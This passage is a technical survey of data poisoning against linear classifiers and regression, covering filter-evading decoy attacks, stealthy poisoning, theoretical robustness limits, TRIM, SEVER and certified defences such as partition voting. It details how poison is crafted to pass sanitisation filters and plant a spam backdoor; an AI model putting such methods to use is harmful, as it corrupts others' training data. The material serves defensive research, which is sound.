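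The loss filter is the hardest for an attacker to anticipate, because it depends on the model that training will produce. Koh and colleagues therefore choose a target model first. They add mislabelled copies of test examples to the clean data and train on the mixture. This produces "decoy" weights with high test error but fairly low loss on the clean data. The attacker then looks for poisoned points that move training towards the decoy and have low loss under it. If the attack works, the trained model will also fit these points, so the loss filter is unlikely to remove them.

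### Error rates at 3% poison

Koh and colleagues ran three attacks against linear SVMs. The influence attack moves two points by gradient steps and puts them back inside the sphere and slab limits after each step. The KKT attack solves for two points whose gradients make the decoy weights optimal. The min-max attack is the 2017 search with the added condition that the decoy must fit each point. The learner used one of the five filters to delete 5% of each class. The table gives the lowest error across the filters, which is what the attacker achieves against the best one.

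| Dataset | Clean error | Influence attack | KKT attack | Min-max attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 0.7% | little change | not run | not run |
| Dogfish | 1.3% | 8% | not run | not run |
| Enron | 2.9% | 18.3% | 22.5% | 23.7% |
| IMDB | 11.9% | too slow | 27.8% | 29.2% |

Updating the filter's limits during the attack raised the influence attack's error on Enron to about 21%. Without the decoy, the min-max attack reached only 10.0% error on Enron because the loss filter caught many of its poisoned points. The decoy also saves time. With it, the KKT attack reached 17% error on Enron in 27 seconds, while the influence attack took 286 minutes.

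The filters still help. Without any filter, the strongest attack that Suya and colleagues tried at 3% poison raised the error on Enron to about 35%, compared with 24% with filters. This comparison is rough because the two teams used different attacks and settings. According to Koh and colleagues, the sphere filter is essential because it limits how far away poisoned points can be, and the slab filter lowers the error by a few more points. The nearest-neighbour and low-rank filters didn't help against these attacks.

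The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test data and the learner's training procedure, and designed the poison to pass all five filters. The filters were purely automatic. The word counts in a poisoned email had to be whole numbers, but the email didn't have to make sense to a person.

Koh and colleagues argue that even if a defender had a perfect model of normally distributed clean data, an attacker could still distort the data's averages. For example, suppose the data has 1,000 independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical clean point lies about 31.6 from the centre. A point with the value 1 in every feature lies at the same distance, so a sphere filter would not flag it. If the attacker adds 3% poison at that point, the average moves by only 0.03 in each feature but by a total distance of about 0.9, compared with 0.03 if there were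 only one feature.

### When the attacker misjudges the learner

The loss filter became much more useful when the attacker was wrong about how the learner trained. Koh and colleagues designed poison for a fully trained SVM, then tested it on one learner that made only a single pass through the data and another that used logistic loss. The attacks on Enron stayed effective against the other four filters, but the loss filter prevented much of the damage. An attacker could respond by choosing poison that the decoy fits by a wider margin.

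Stronger regularisation had mixed effects. With the sphere filter, test error generally rose as λ increased, even though the poison was the same. The loss filter sometimes caught more of the poison at larger λ. The rise in error seems to conflict with the image experiments of Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, in which a larger λ limited the damage, but those experiments used no filter and tuned λ on trusted data. On Enron, the sphere filter had already removed the most extreme points, and Koh and colleagues suggest that a strongly regularised model has too little freedom to fit both the poison and the clean emails.

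### Filters made for Beta poisoning

Since a clump of poison can fool a filter that looks for isolated points, a learner might look for clumps instead. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, use this idea against Beta poisoning, which places mislabelled points in the densest part of the opposite class. They proposed four filters and tested them on pairs of classes, such as 4s and 6s from MNIST or aeroplanes and ships from CIFAR-10, with 20% poison. Precision is the share of deleted points that were poison, and recall is the share of the poison that the filter deleted.

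| The filter deletes a point if | MNIST: precision, recall | CIFAR-10: precision, recall | CIFAR-100: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| it is unusually close to its nearest neighbours | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 96.6% |
| it lies within a set distance of the opposite class's centre | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 98.3%, 98.3% |
| it belongs to the cluster nearest to that centre | 100%, 100% | 95.2%, 100% | 100%, 98.3% |
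| its nearest 10% and nearest 20% of points have different majority labels | 54.5%, 100% | 61.9%, 98.0% | 39.3%, 95.0% |

The last filter is costly. On MNIST, its precision implies that it deleted about a fifth of the clean digits along with the poison.

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because Gulciftci and Gursoy chose the settings that gave each filter its highest accuracy. A learner can't do that without already knowing which points are poison. The first filter worked best with a distance threshold between 3 and 5; it missed poison below that range and deleted clean images above it. To use the two filters that measure distance from the opposite class's centre, the learner must also know which class the attacker is targeting or run them on both classes.

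Gulciftci and Gursoy leave the question of evading the filters to future work. An attacker could spread the poison out until its spacing matched that of clean images, or move it somewhat away from the class centre. Either change might weaken the attack, but no one has measured by how much. The first filter could also miss smaller attacks. It averages each point's distances to the nearest 10% of the dataset, so if poison makes up only 3%, most of a poisoned point's neighbours are clean points at ordinary distances.

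### Poison that looks like noise

In linear regression, the attacker can make each label only slightly wrong, which is impossible when the label must be +1 or −1. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, use this freedom to trade damage against the risk of detection. Their attacker maximises

α · (error on clean validation data) − (1 − α) · R,

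where both parts have been rescaled to similar sizes. To define the detection risk R, take the line (or plane) that fits the clean data and let σ be the typical size of its errors. Shift the line up by σ and down by σ, calculate the average squared error of the poison around each shifted line, and multiply the two results. R is zero when all the poison lies on one of these lines, where its errors are no larger than ordinary noise. With α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and with α = 0.1 mostly about stealth.

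Such poison is weak, so the attacker needs a lot of it. Suppose a fraction q of the training points lie σ above the clean line, with inputs distributed like the clean ones. Least squares then raises the line by qσ, which adds q²σ² to an average squared error of about σ². If 45% of the points are poisoned, the error grows by only about 20%. The attacker can increase the error more by placing the points where they tilt the line.

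Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested the attack on four datasets (loan interest rates, heart disease, house prices and appliance energy use), with up to 45% of the data poisoned. They consider this much poisoning realistic when the data come from many identical sensors with the same security flaw. The attacker knew the training data and the model but not the defence. The defences were TRIM, which repeatedly refits the model to the points with the smallest errors; SEVER, which removes points with suspicious gradients; and Huber regression, which limits the influence of large errors.

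Most of these defences gave a higher test error than no defence against the stealthiest attack. Even with α = 1, some of them helped only when poison made up less than about 15% of the data. Once there is enough poison to pull the fitted line towards it, clean points can have larger errors than poisoned ones, and a filter based on errors then deletes clean points instead. The settings probably made the results worse, since TRIM and SEVER discarded 40% of the training data at every level of poisoning. At low levels, most of the discarded data must have been clean.

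The same paper proposes a defence called BayesClean. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives a standard deviation for each prediction, and deletes points whose labels are too far from the prediction. The learner doesn't have to guess how much poison there is. When the poison doesn't fit the clean data, the estimated noise grows and the limits widen, so the filter keeps more of the clean points. In the tests, the limit was only half a standard deviation. With normal noise and no poison, a band that narrow around the prediction would exclude about 62% of the clean data, although the published formula is not symmetric around the prediction.

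BayesClean did better than most other defences when more than 20–30% of the data was poisoned, including against stealthy attacks, and was competitive at lower levels. Another defence, DUTI, also did well on every dataset except house prices, but it relies on a small set of trusted data.

No one has yet reported how BayesClean performs against an attacker who knows its limits. Only two of these five sanitisation studies, Steinhardt et al. and Koh et al., tested filters against an attacker who knew the filter.

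## Can a linear classifier be trained to withstand poisoned data?

A learner who can't filter out every poisoned point can instead change the training method so that the remaining poison does less harm. This can help only to a limited extent, because two different true rules can lead to the same poisoned dataset.

### A limit for every learner

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, prove the limit with four points, which can be drawn as the corners of a diamond. The right corner is always positive and the left one always negative. Rule A makes the top corner positive and the bottom one negative, and rule B swaps those two labels. A linear classifier can represent either rule.

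Suppose rule A is true. The clean data have 90 positive examples at the right corner and 10 at the top, plus 90 negative examples at the left corner and 10 at the bottom. The attacker adds 10 positive examples at the bottom and 10 negative ones at the top. Under rule B, the top corner is negative and the bottom positive, so the attacker instead adds 10 positive examples at the top and 10 negative ones at the bottom. The learner receives the same 220 examples either way. Whichever label it gives the top corner is wrong under one of the rules, and under that rule the classifier misclassifies at least 10% of one class.

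The attacker controls 20 of the 220 examples, or 1/11. Replacing 10% with a general error rate e gives the threshold of e/(1 + e) from the 1993 result. More data or computing power doesn't raise this threshold.

Under malicious noise, the attacker can replace a random share ε of the training examples. Under nasty noise, the attacker sees the whole training set and chooses which share ε to replace. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the lowest error that a learner can guarantee without randomising its predictions is ε/(1 − ε) under malicious noise and 2ε under nasty noise. To see where the 2 comes from, suppose that 20% of all inputs are identical. An attacker who alters 10% of the data can flip half of their labels, which leaves an even split, so the learner may guess wrong on all 20%.

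A learner with unlimited time can get within a constant factor of both limits by finding the classifier that makes the fewest training errors. Finding it is NP-hard for linear classifiers, which is one reason to minimise a convex loss instead.

### One point against a convex loss

Park, Weimer and Lee (2017) prove in *Resilient Linear Classification* that, for learners that minimise a convex loss such as the hinge or logistic loss, moving one training point can be enough to make the classifier get a whole class wrong. Their attacker can move a given number of training points any distance. They measure the damage by the error rate on the original training points, taking whichever class does worse.

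The proof generalises the one-point reversal in the ten-point example. A convex loss that falls as the margin grows must rise without limit as the margin becomes more negative. The attacker can therefore move one point so far away that misclassifying it would add more to the loss than misclassifying an entire class.

A learner that counts errors doesn't have this problem, because a distant point still counts as only one error. But it can fail completely if the attacker alters half of either class, or as many points in total as the smaller class contains. Park and colleagues remove the second weakness by requiring the classifier to be right on more than half of the training points in each class. No learner they consider can withstand the alteration of half a class in every dataset, so the constrained learner is as resilient as possible in this sense.

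Its guarantee below that limit is still weak. With 50 points per class and 10 altered in each, it allows an error rate of up to 60% in a class.

Park and colleagues tested the three learners on heart recordings, with 37 training examples in one class and 49 in the other. The SVM had no regularisation. These are the error rates in the worse class, measured on the original training data:

| Recordings altered | SVM | Fewest errors | Fewest errors, with majority rule |
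|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 16 in one class, 21 in the other | 100% | 100% | 59.5% |

The error-counting learners needed integer programming, which was so slow that the experiment used only a fifth of the training data. Limiting the range of the features would stop the one-point attack with much less computation. Park and colleagues doubt that a designer will generally know the right range, but it is known at least for pixels.

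### Removing directions with too much variance

To do better in reasonable time, a learner needs to know something about the clean data. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017), in *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise*, cite evidence that, without such knowledge, no efficient algorithm can do much better than guessing, even if only a tiny constant fraction of the data is poisoned. The evidence depends on plausible but unproven assumptions about computational complexity.

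One simple learner uses the average of yx (label times input) over the training set as its weight vector. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and the true boundary passes through its centre, this average points in the right direction. But with d features its length is only about 0.8/√d when d is large, because most of each input cancels out. With 10,000 features, the length is 0.008. If 1% of the training data is poison that all points the opposite way, it contributes a vector of length 0.01 to the average, which is enough to reverse the classifier.

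Coordinated poison leaves a trace, however. In this example, it raises the variance along its direction to about 100 times the normal level. Klivans, Long and Servedio (2009), in *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, use this in a four-step algorithm (a halfspace is the region on one side of a linear boundary):

1. Draw a sample of m examples.
2. Find the direction in which the inputs vary most. If their mean squared value along it is below 10(log m)/d, go to step 4.
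3. Delete every example whose squared value along that direction is at least 10(log m)/d, then return to step 2.
4. Average yx over the remaining examples.

Some poison may remain when the loop ends, but it can't be both plentiful and well coordinated. It can shift the average by at most √(εV), where V is the highest variance the algorithm allows. As the number of features d grows, V shrinks in proportion to 1/d, apart from a logarithmic factor, so this shift shrinks at the same rate as the clean average. The method reaches error e when the poisoning fraction is at most about e²/log(d/e). Without the deletions, the limit is about e/√d, which is much lower when there are many features.

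This step can catch clumps of poison that evade other filters. In the earlier example with 1,000 features, a clump of 3% poison passed a sphere filter because it was at an ordinary distance from the center. The variance along the direction of that clump is about 31 times the clean level.

The published threshold is far too loose for practical use, though. With 10,000 features and a trillion examples, it allows a variance of up to 276 times the clean level, so the 1% attack above would pass. When the step deletes points, the proof guarantees that at least 11 billion of them are poisoned and at most 1.7 million are clean.

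Klivans and colleagues extend the method to isotropic log-concave distributions, such as the standard normal, which have mean zero, variance 1 in every direction and a density whose logarithm is concave. The average gives only a weak classifier here, so they combine many weak classifiers using a form of boosting that limits the weight of any one example. The tolerable poisoning fraction drops to about e³/log²(d/e).

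### Narrowing in on the boundary

Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013), in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise*, remove the dependence on d for the same kind of data. Their method returns to the hinge loss but applies it to a shrinking part of the input space. Each round has four steps:

1. Keep only the examples in a narrow band around the current boundary.
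2. Reduce the weight of examples that create suspicious variance within the band.
3. Minimise a hinge loss scaled to the width of the band, considering only classifiers close to the current one.
4. Make the band narrower and repeat.

All the classifiers still under consideration give nearly the same answers outside the band, so poison placed there can do little harm. Inside the band, a moderately low error rate is enough for the new classifier to cut the overall error by a constant factor, because the band contains only a small share of all inputs. The number of rounds grows only with log(1/e).

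An attacker may put all the poison inside the band. If 0.1% of the data are poisoned and the band contains 5% of the clean data, about 2% of the points in the band are poisoned. Once the band contains only 0.1% of the clean data, half of its points are poisoned, and no learner could make progress. This is why the tolerable poisoning fraction is proportional to e, matching the limit of Kearns and Li up to a constant factor.

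On the same data, a single round of ordinary hinge-loss minimisation tolerates a poisoning rate of only about e²/√d, even with the best scaling. Awasthi and colleagues point out that the attacker can place all the poison directly opposite the true weight vector. A convex loss is still useful if the learner controls which examples to include and how to weight them.

Diakonikolas and colleagues later achieved an error proportional to ε on normally distributed data with nasty noise. Their method also works when the boundary doesn't pass through the centre of the data.

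### How much poison can theory now handle?

In *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise*, Long and Servedio instead assume only that every clean point lies at least a distance γ from the true boundary. They prove that minimising a convex substitute for the error rate can't tolerate a poisoning fraction above roughly eγ. Their own algorithm, which doesn't minimise a convex loss, tolerates a slightly larger fraction.

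Combining the two kinds of assumption helps much more. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2024) assumes that the clean data have such a gap and come from a mixture of log-concave distributions. Its algorithm gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 so that the weighted variance is limited in every direction, then minimises the weighted hinge loss.

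The proof uses the gradient at the minimum. If the classifier gets a typical input wrong, many clean training points have similar scores and also violate the margin. Their combined gradient pulls the classifier towards the right answer. The weights limit how strongly the poison can pull the other way, so the total gradient can't be zero, and training would not have stopped there.

The table compares these results for algorithms that run in polynomial time. Except in the last row, it leaves out constant factors.

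| Source | Assumption about the clean data | Poisoning fraction tolerated for error e |
|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Li | none | e/d |
| Klivans and colleagues | uniform on a sphere | e²/log(d/e) |
| Awasthi and colleagues | isotropic log-concave | e |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues | normal | e, under nasty noise |
| Long and Servedio | gap γ around the boundary | eγ√log(1/γ) |
| Shen | gap and mixture of log-concave distributions | 1/2³², for any e |

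Shen's algorithm tolerates a constant fraction of poisoned examples, while every earlier efficient algorithm tolerated less as either the target error or the gap shrank. But that constant is 1/2³², or about one example in 4.3 billion. For 100 features, a target error of 10% and a 90% chance of success, the theorem requires roughly 200 billion training examples, of which about 50 could be poisoned. The required gap also grows as the target error falls. Shen made little effort to improve the constants, so the algorithm may do much better than its guarantee.

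These assumptions about continuous data don't fit a spam filter that records only whether each word is present. If two features are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, their sum is zero half the time, so half of all inputs can lie exactly on a boundary. The proofs for log-concave data rely on this not happening.

*A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem for features that are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. The algorithm first identifies the few features with the largest weights. It learns those weights by treating the combined effect of the other features as approximately normal noise, then learns the smaller weights with a hinge loss. If only a few features matter, it uses linear programming to find the classifier instead.

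The error is at most a constant times a small power of the poisoning fraction, plus any accuracy target the user sets. When the attacker alters only labels, the proven power is 1/25. If 1% of the data is poisoned, 0.01 to the power 1/25 is 0.83, which as an error rate is worse than guessing. Chandrasekaran and colleagues think the power could be improved. So far, the result shows that a fast algorithm exists in principle, but it doesn't cover real emails, because their words aren't independent and don't each appear half the time.

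Most results in the table are for malicious noise, so they might not cover nasty noise, where the attacker chooses which examples to replace. Blanc and colleagues show that if an efficient algorithm works for every distribution under malicious noise, another efficient algorithm can handle nasty noise at the same rate, with an error higher by about ε. They also show that if the algorithm works only for one known distribution, the tolerable rate can fall by any factor under nasty noise, assuming standard cryptography is secure.

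The rate falls by only about half for learners whose output doesn't change when someone adds the same input twice, once with each label. Simple averaging has this property because the two copies cancel. Minimizing the hinge loss does not, because a contradictory pair adds a loss of at least 2, and more when the score is far from zero.

### TRIM: keep the points that fit

Practical methods rely less on a known distribution. Jagielski and colleagues introduced TRIM for linear regression in 2018, and the same steps work with a ridge classifier or any other loss:

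1. Estimate the number of clean points, n, and train on some starting set of n points.
2. Calculate the loss of every training point and keep the n points with the lowest losses.
3. Retrain on those points, and repeat until the selection stops changing.

Neither step can raise the total loss of the selected points, so the process eventually stops. Suppose the attacker adds m points to n clean ones, and TRIM finds the best possible selection of n points. It could have selected exactly the clean points, so the total loss of its selection is no higher than the clean model's. At least n − m of the selected points are clean, so the average loss on those clean points is at most n/(n − m) times the clean model's average, or 1.11 times when m is 10% of n. This guarantee doesn't cover the clean points that TRIM leaves out.

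TRIM may also stop before it finds the best selection. If the point x = 11 with label −1 is added to the ten-point example and TRIM starts by fitting all eleven points with squared loss, the initial slope is −0.008. Each clean point has a loss of about 1.02, but the poisoned point has a loss of only 0.84 because its large input produces a score closer to its label. TRIM therefore keeps the poisoned point, drops a clean one, and ends with a slope of −0.015, which leaves the classifier reversed.

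Starting from random sets of ten points would help here. One set in eleven leaves out the poisoned point and gives a loss of zero, so the learner can select it as the best. But with 30 poisoned points among 1,030, a random set of 1,000 would almost never leave out all 30.

Proda, a later method that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe, instead fits a model to each of many small random groups of points. It then selects the points that fit each model best, retrains on them, and keeps the model with the lowest error. If 20% of the data are poisoned, about one group in 87 is entirely clean when groups have 20 points, but only about one in 5 billion when they have 100. A linear model generally needs at least as many points as features, so finding a clean group quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows.

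### SEVER: look for gradients that line up

SEVER, which Diakonikolas and another group of colleagues published in 2019, examines gradients instead of losses:

1. Train the model on all the current points.
2. Calculate the gradient of each point's loss at the trained weights, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most, which is the top singular direction of the matrix that lists them.
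4. Score each point by the square of its gradient along that direction.
5. Remove points with high scores and repeat.

In the ten-point example, SEVER finds the poisoned point that TRIM kept. With half the squared error as the loss, each clean point has a gradient of about −1.01 at the slope of −0.008. The gradients must add up to zero, so the poisoned point has a gradient of about 10.1. Its score is 100 times that of any clean point, and removing it restores the slope to 1.

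The same balance leads to a general guarantee. Let g be the average gradient of the clean points after the last round of training, with no penalty. If a fraction ε of the remaining points is poisoned, those points must have an average gradient of −g(1 − ε)/ε. The difference between the two groups alone creates a variance of ‖g‖²(1 − ε)/ε along g. If no direction has a variance above V, then

‖g‖ ≤ √(εV/(1 − ε)).

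If V = 1 and 1% of the data is poisoned, the clean gradient has length at most 0.10. For a convex loss, the clean loss is then above its minimum by at most 0.10 times the distance between the trained weights and the best ones. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so a small gradient wouldn't imply a nearly minimal loss. To use the guarantee, the learner must know that clean gradients vary little. Otherwise, reaching a low V could require removing many clean points.

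At 45% poison, the limit rises to 0.90, almost as large as the typical spread of the gradients. This helps explain why the stealthy regression attacks of 2026, which used up to that much poison, got past SEVER. Each poisoned point had an ordinary error, so its gradient could look ordinary too. TRIM has the same difficulty because ordinary errors don't produce unusually high losses. In the ten-point example with inputs limited to length 1, adding eleven flipped points makes both methods remove clean points first.

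Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also note that most defences for regression need to know the poisoning fraction. Setting it too low leaves poison in the data, while setting it too high removes clean points, which with TRIM are the ones the model fits worst. For example, if 5% of a company's legitimate emails are in a second language and look unlike the rest, a 5% trim might remove all of them from a filter's training data. Clean points are lost this way even if no one has attacked the data. TRIM and SEVER also retrain the model in every round, and SEVER needs a gradient for every example.

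## Can it be proved that a prediction would survive poisoning?

Most of the guarantees described so far limit a classifier's average error. For example, with a fixed filter, Steinhardt and colleagues could rule out any attack that pushed the error on 1s and 7s above about 7%. But an attacker who wants to change the decision on one loan application may still succeed, because a limit on average error allows some mistakes and that application may be one of them. A certificate for one prediction is a number r with a proof that no change to r training labels (or r training points, depending on the attack) would alter that prediction.

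The learner can compute such a certificate from data that has already been poisoned. If an attacker changed r labels, the clean training set is r changes away from the poisoned one, so a certificate for r label changes proves that the clean data would have led to the same prediction.

A certificate doesn't show that the prediction is right, so researchers report certified accuracy at r, the share of test inputs whose predictions are both correct and certified against r changes. This measure assumes that the attacker can choose a different set of changes for each test input.

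### The label-flip budget

The label-flip budget, the measure from Gupta and colleagues described earlier, is the fewest labels that must change before some linear classifier fits all the training data and gives a test input the attacker's label. It equals the fewest errors that any linear classifier giving the input that label makes on the original training data.

Their proof that this budget is NP-complete to compute turns a graph problem into a training set. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge, and finding the smallest one is a standard hard problem. For a triangle, the smallest cover has two vertices. The construction gives each vertex its own feature and adds one shared feature:

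- Each vertex becomes a training point with a 1 in its own feature and the label −1.
- Each edge becomes a training point with a 1 in the features of its two ends and in the shared feature, and the label +1.
- The test input has a 1 only in the shared feature, and the attacker wants it to get the label −1.

A classifier without an offset labels the test input −1 only if the shared feature has a negative weight. An edge can then keep its label of +1 only if at least one of its ends has a positive weight, and the attacker must flip the label of that vertex. The flipped vertices therefore have to cover every edge. Flipping an edge's own label doesn't help, because flipping one of its ends instead takes the same number of flips.

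The published proof also allows an offset, but the construction fails with one. With every weight at 0.5 and an offset of −1, the classifier fits all the labels and gives the test input the label −1 even if the attacker flips no labels. The proof can easily be repaired by adding n copies of an all-zero input with the label +1, where n is the number of vertices in the graph. The attacker would then have to flip the labels of all n copies to make a negative offset possible.

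### Bounds on 15 datasets

Since the exact budget is hard to compute, Gupta and colleagues calculate a range. For the lower bound, they split the training set into parts and use an integer program to find the fewest errors that a classifier can make on each part while giving the test input the desired label. The program has a yes-or-no variable for every point that the classifier might get wrong. Any such classifier makes at least the minimum number of errors on every part, so the sum of these minimums can't exceed the budget.

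The upper bound comes from training an ordinary linear classifier on the original points plus copies of the test input with the desired label, then counting how many of the original points it gets wrong. The number of copies is one more than the number of original training points.

These are averages over the test inputs for six of the 15 datasets. The last column shows how often a newly trained classifier gave the desired label after the attacker flipped the labels found for the upper bound.

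| Dataset | Features | Training points | Lower bound | Upper bound | Desired label obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0 or 4 | 16 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 (0.8%) | 17% |
| Letters, D or O | 16 | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38.2 (2.9%) | 55% |
| Essay scores | 768 | 11,678 | 0.00 | 351 (3.0%) | 22% |
| Census income | 41 | 80,136 | 87.2 | 2,542 (3.2%) | 33% |
| Pullover or shirt | 784 | 10,800 | 0.01 | 1,390 (12.9%) | 98% |
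| Loans | 18 | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 (31.7%) | 93% |

Of all 15 datasets, the digits have the lowest upper bound as a share of the training labels, and the loans have the highest. The lowest average of 3% mentioned earlier comes from the paper's introduction and doesn't match the paper's figure for the digits. Flipping the labels of two other 0s can change the prediction for the handwritten 0 to a 4.

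The lower bounds are much less informative, averaging below one on 11 of the 15 datasets. Splitting the data is probably the main reason. A linear classifier with d features and an offset can usually fit any labels on d training points and still give the test input either label, so a part with d or fewer points usually adds nothing to the bound.

Even the exact budget would not certify a particular learner's prediction. An SVM doesn't have to fit every training label, so its prediction can change before the attacker has made enough flips for a perfect fit. On the loan data, many of the flips in the budget may be of points that no good linear classifier classifies correctly. The prediction can also stay the same after all the flips, as it often did on the digits, because other linear classifiers fit the altered labels too.

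### Adding noise to the labels

The problem becomes easier when the learner is fixed. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) certifies a classifier that trains a model on each of a set of noisy copies of the training data and predicts by majority vote. In each copy, every label flips independently with probability q.

A few flips by the attacker make little difference to the distribution of the noisy labels, so they can't overturn a large majority. If the winning class gets a share p of the votes, the prediction is safe against r flips as long as

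r ≤ log(1/(4p(1 − p))) / [2(1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q)].

When 99% of the votes agree, noise of q = 0.1 gives a limit of 0.92, which is too low to certify even one flip. Raising q to 0.4 raises the limit to 19.9, which certifies 19 flips, but the heavier noise makes 99% agreement harder to reach. A tighter formula certifies about twice as many flips but takes more computation.

Training thousands of models would be expensive, but least squares makes it unnecessary. With labels of 0 and 1, a least-squares classifier gives a test input the score

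c₁y₁ + c₂y₂ + … + cₙyₙ

and predicts class 1 if the score is at least ½. The coefficients cᵢ depend on the inputs and the regularisation but not on the labels. Under the noise, the score is a sum of independent random terms, and a standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, limits the probability that it falls on the wrong side of ½. This gives a safe value for p without any sampling, at little more than the cost of an ordinary prediction.

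Rosenfeld and colleagues tested this on Dogfish, with 1,800 training images and features from a frozen network that had not been trained on dogs or fish. Without the defence, an attacker could change more than 99% of the predictions with at most 23 flips each. The smoothed classifier labelled 81.3% of the test images correctly with a guarantee that 23 flips would not change those predictions. On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, certified accuracy was 50% at 175 flips. Smoothing reduced accuracy even without an attack, from 99.1% to 94.5% on the 1-versus-7 digits.

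### Voting over separate parts of the data

Noise in the labels gives no protection against an attacker who adds new points. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) covers this case with a simpler vote, dividing the training set into k parts and training a separate voting model on each. An added point can enter only one part, so it can change only one vote.

Suppose 25 models vote on an email, 17 for spam and 8 for legitimate. Each vote the attacker changes reduces the lead by two. After four changes the vote is 13 to 12 and the email is still classified as spam, but a fifth makes it 12 to 13. The certificate is therefore four. In general, the certificate is half the winner's lead over the runner-up, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties when there are more than two classes or an even number of models.

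The proof requires that the part a point goes into depends only on the point itself. If the learner assigned points to the parts in turn, inserting one at the start would shift all the others into different parts. Levine and Feizi assign points using a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each point into a number. Altering an existing point counts as one deletion and one insertion, because the altered point may land in a different part. If the attacker can change only labels, the learner can assign points by their inputs alone, so each changed label affects only one part.

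Each model must also give the same result whenever it trains on the same data. A convex learner with a unique minimum does this automatically, apart from rounding errors. For neural networks, Levine and Feizi had to sort the training data and fix the random seeds.

The label-flip experiments on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs used linear classifiers on features learned from the unlabelled images. The budget in the table is the number of changes at which certified accuracy is 50%.

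| Attack | Dataset | Training points | Models | Budget | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flips | CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 linear | 25 | 90.9% |
| Label flips | CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 linear | 392 | 89.0% |
| Label flips | Traffic signs | 39,209 | 400 linear | 176 | 95.8% |
| Added or deleted points | MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 networks | 509 | 93.4% |
| Added or deleted points | CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 networks | 9 | 70.2% |

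A vote among k models can't certify more than k/2 changes, so certifying against many changes requires many models, each trained on little data. The 1,000 linear classifiers had only about 50 labelled images each but were right 75.8% of the time on average, compared with 56.4% for networks trained from scratch on 1,000 images each. Simple models on good features are well suited to this defence, although the guarantee then holds only if the attacker can't influence the features.

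The 1-versus-7 task is an extreme case because its images fall neatly into two clusters, as few datasets do. Levine and Feizi first grouped the unlabelled images into these clusters, then gave each of 13,007 models a single labelled image, so the models only had to learn which cluster contained the 1s. The vote was right on 95.5% of the test images and could withstand 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of the training set.

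*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that training models on separate parts of the data and having them vote is close to the best possible defence. It conjectures that if a learner needs at least n examples to get an input right, a training set of N examples can tolerate a number of poisoned points proportional to N/n. The paper shows that, if the conjecture is true, this defence is optimal up to a constant factor, provided the models learn from as few examples as possible. For instance, if a filter can learn from 400 emails, splitting 10,000 emails among 25 models could protect the vote against up to 12 changes. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantees with a variant called Finite Aggregation, which uses each training point in several models.

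Voting also limits backdoors. In the earlier spam example, one poisoned email containing a made-up word was enough to plant a backdoor in an SVM. With 25 models, that email can change only one vote. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this protection assumes the trigger doesn't work without poisoned training data. If the trigger alone causes models trained on clean data to misclassify inputs, the vote will be wrong however few points the attacker adds.

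### Exact certificates for kernel machines

Certificates based on counting votes make the worst-case assumption that a single change to a model's training data can reverse its prediction. A certificate that uses the mathematics of the model can give a stronger guarantee. Such a certificate is harder to derive for a kernel SVM than for least squares, because flipping one label can change all the dual weights.

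In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) write the optimality conditions of an SVM without an offset into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The unknowns are the altered labels and the dual weights of the SVM trained on them. Solving the program finds the set of up to r label flips that moves the test score furthest towards the other class. If that score is still on the original side of zero, no set of up to r flips can change the prediction.

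The score contains products of labels and dual weights, but these don't require any approximation. Since yᵢ is either +1 or −1 and αᵢ lies between 0 and C, the product zᵢ = αᵢyᵢ satisfies

−αᵢ ≤ zᵢ ≤ αᵢ,
αᵢ − C(1 − yᵢ) ≤ zᵢ ≤ C(1 + yᵢ) − αᵢ.

When yᵢ = 1, the only value that satisfies all four inequalities is αᵢ, and when yᵢ = −1 it is −αᵢ. The other products in the optimality conditions can be handled similarly, so the certificate is exact. In the earlier attack on logistic regression, the products involved two continuous unknowns, so linear inequalities could only restrict the products to a range.

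A second version of the program certifies the whole test set at once. The victim trains only one model, so the attacker has to choose one set of flips for all the test inputs. A single shared set usually does less damage than the worst flips chosen for each input separately.

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who changes the features of existing points by a limited amount. The SVM's dual problem depends on the features only through the kernel values. The paper therefore calculates the lowest and highest possible kernel value for each pair of points and lets the values in the program vary between them. For a backdoor, the kernel values between the test input and the training points can vary too, to account for a small trigger added to the test input.

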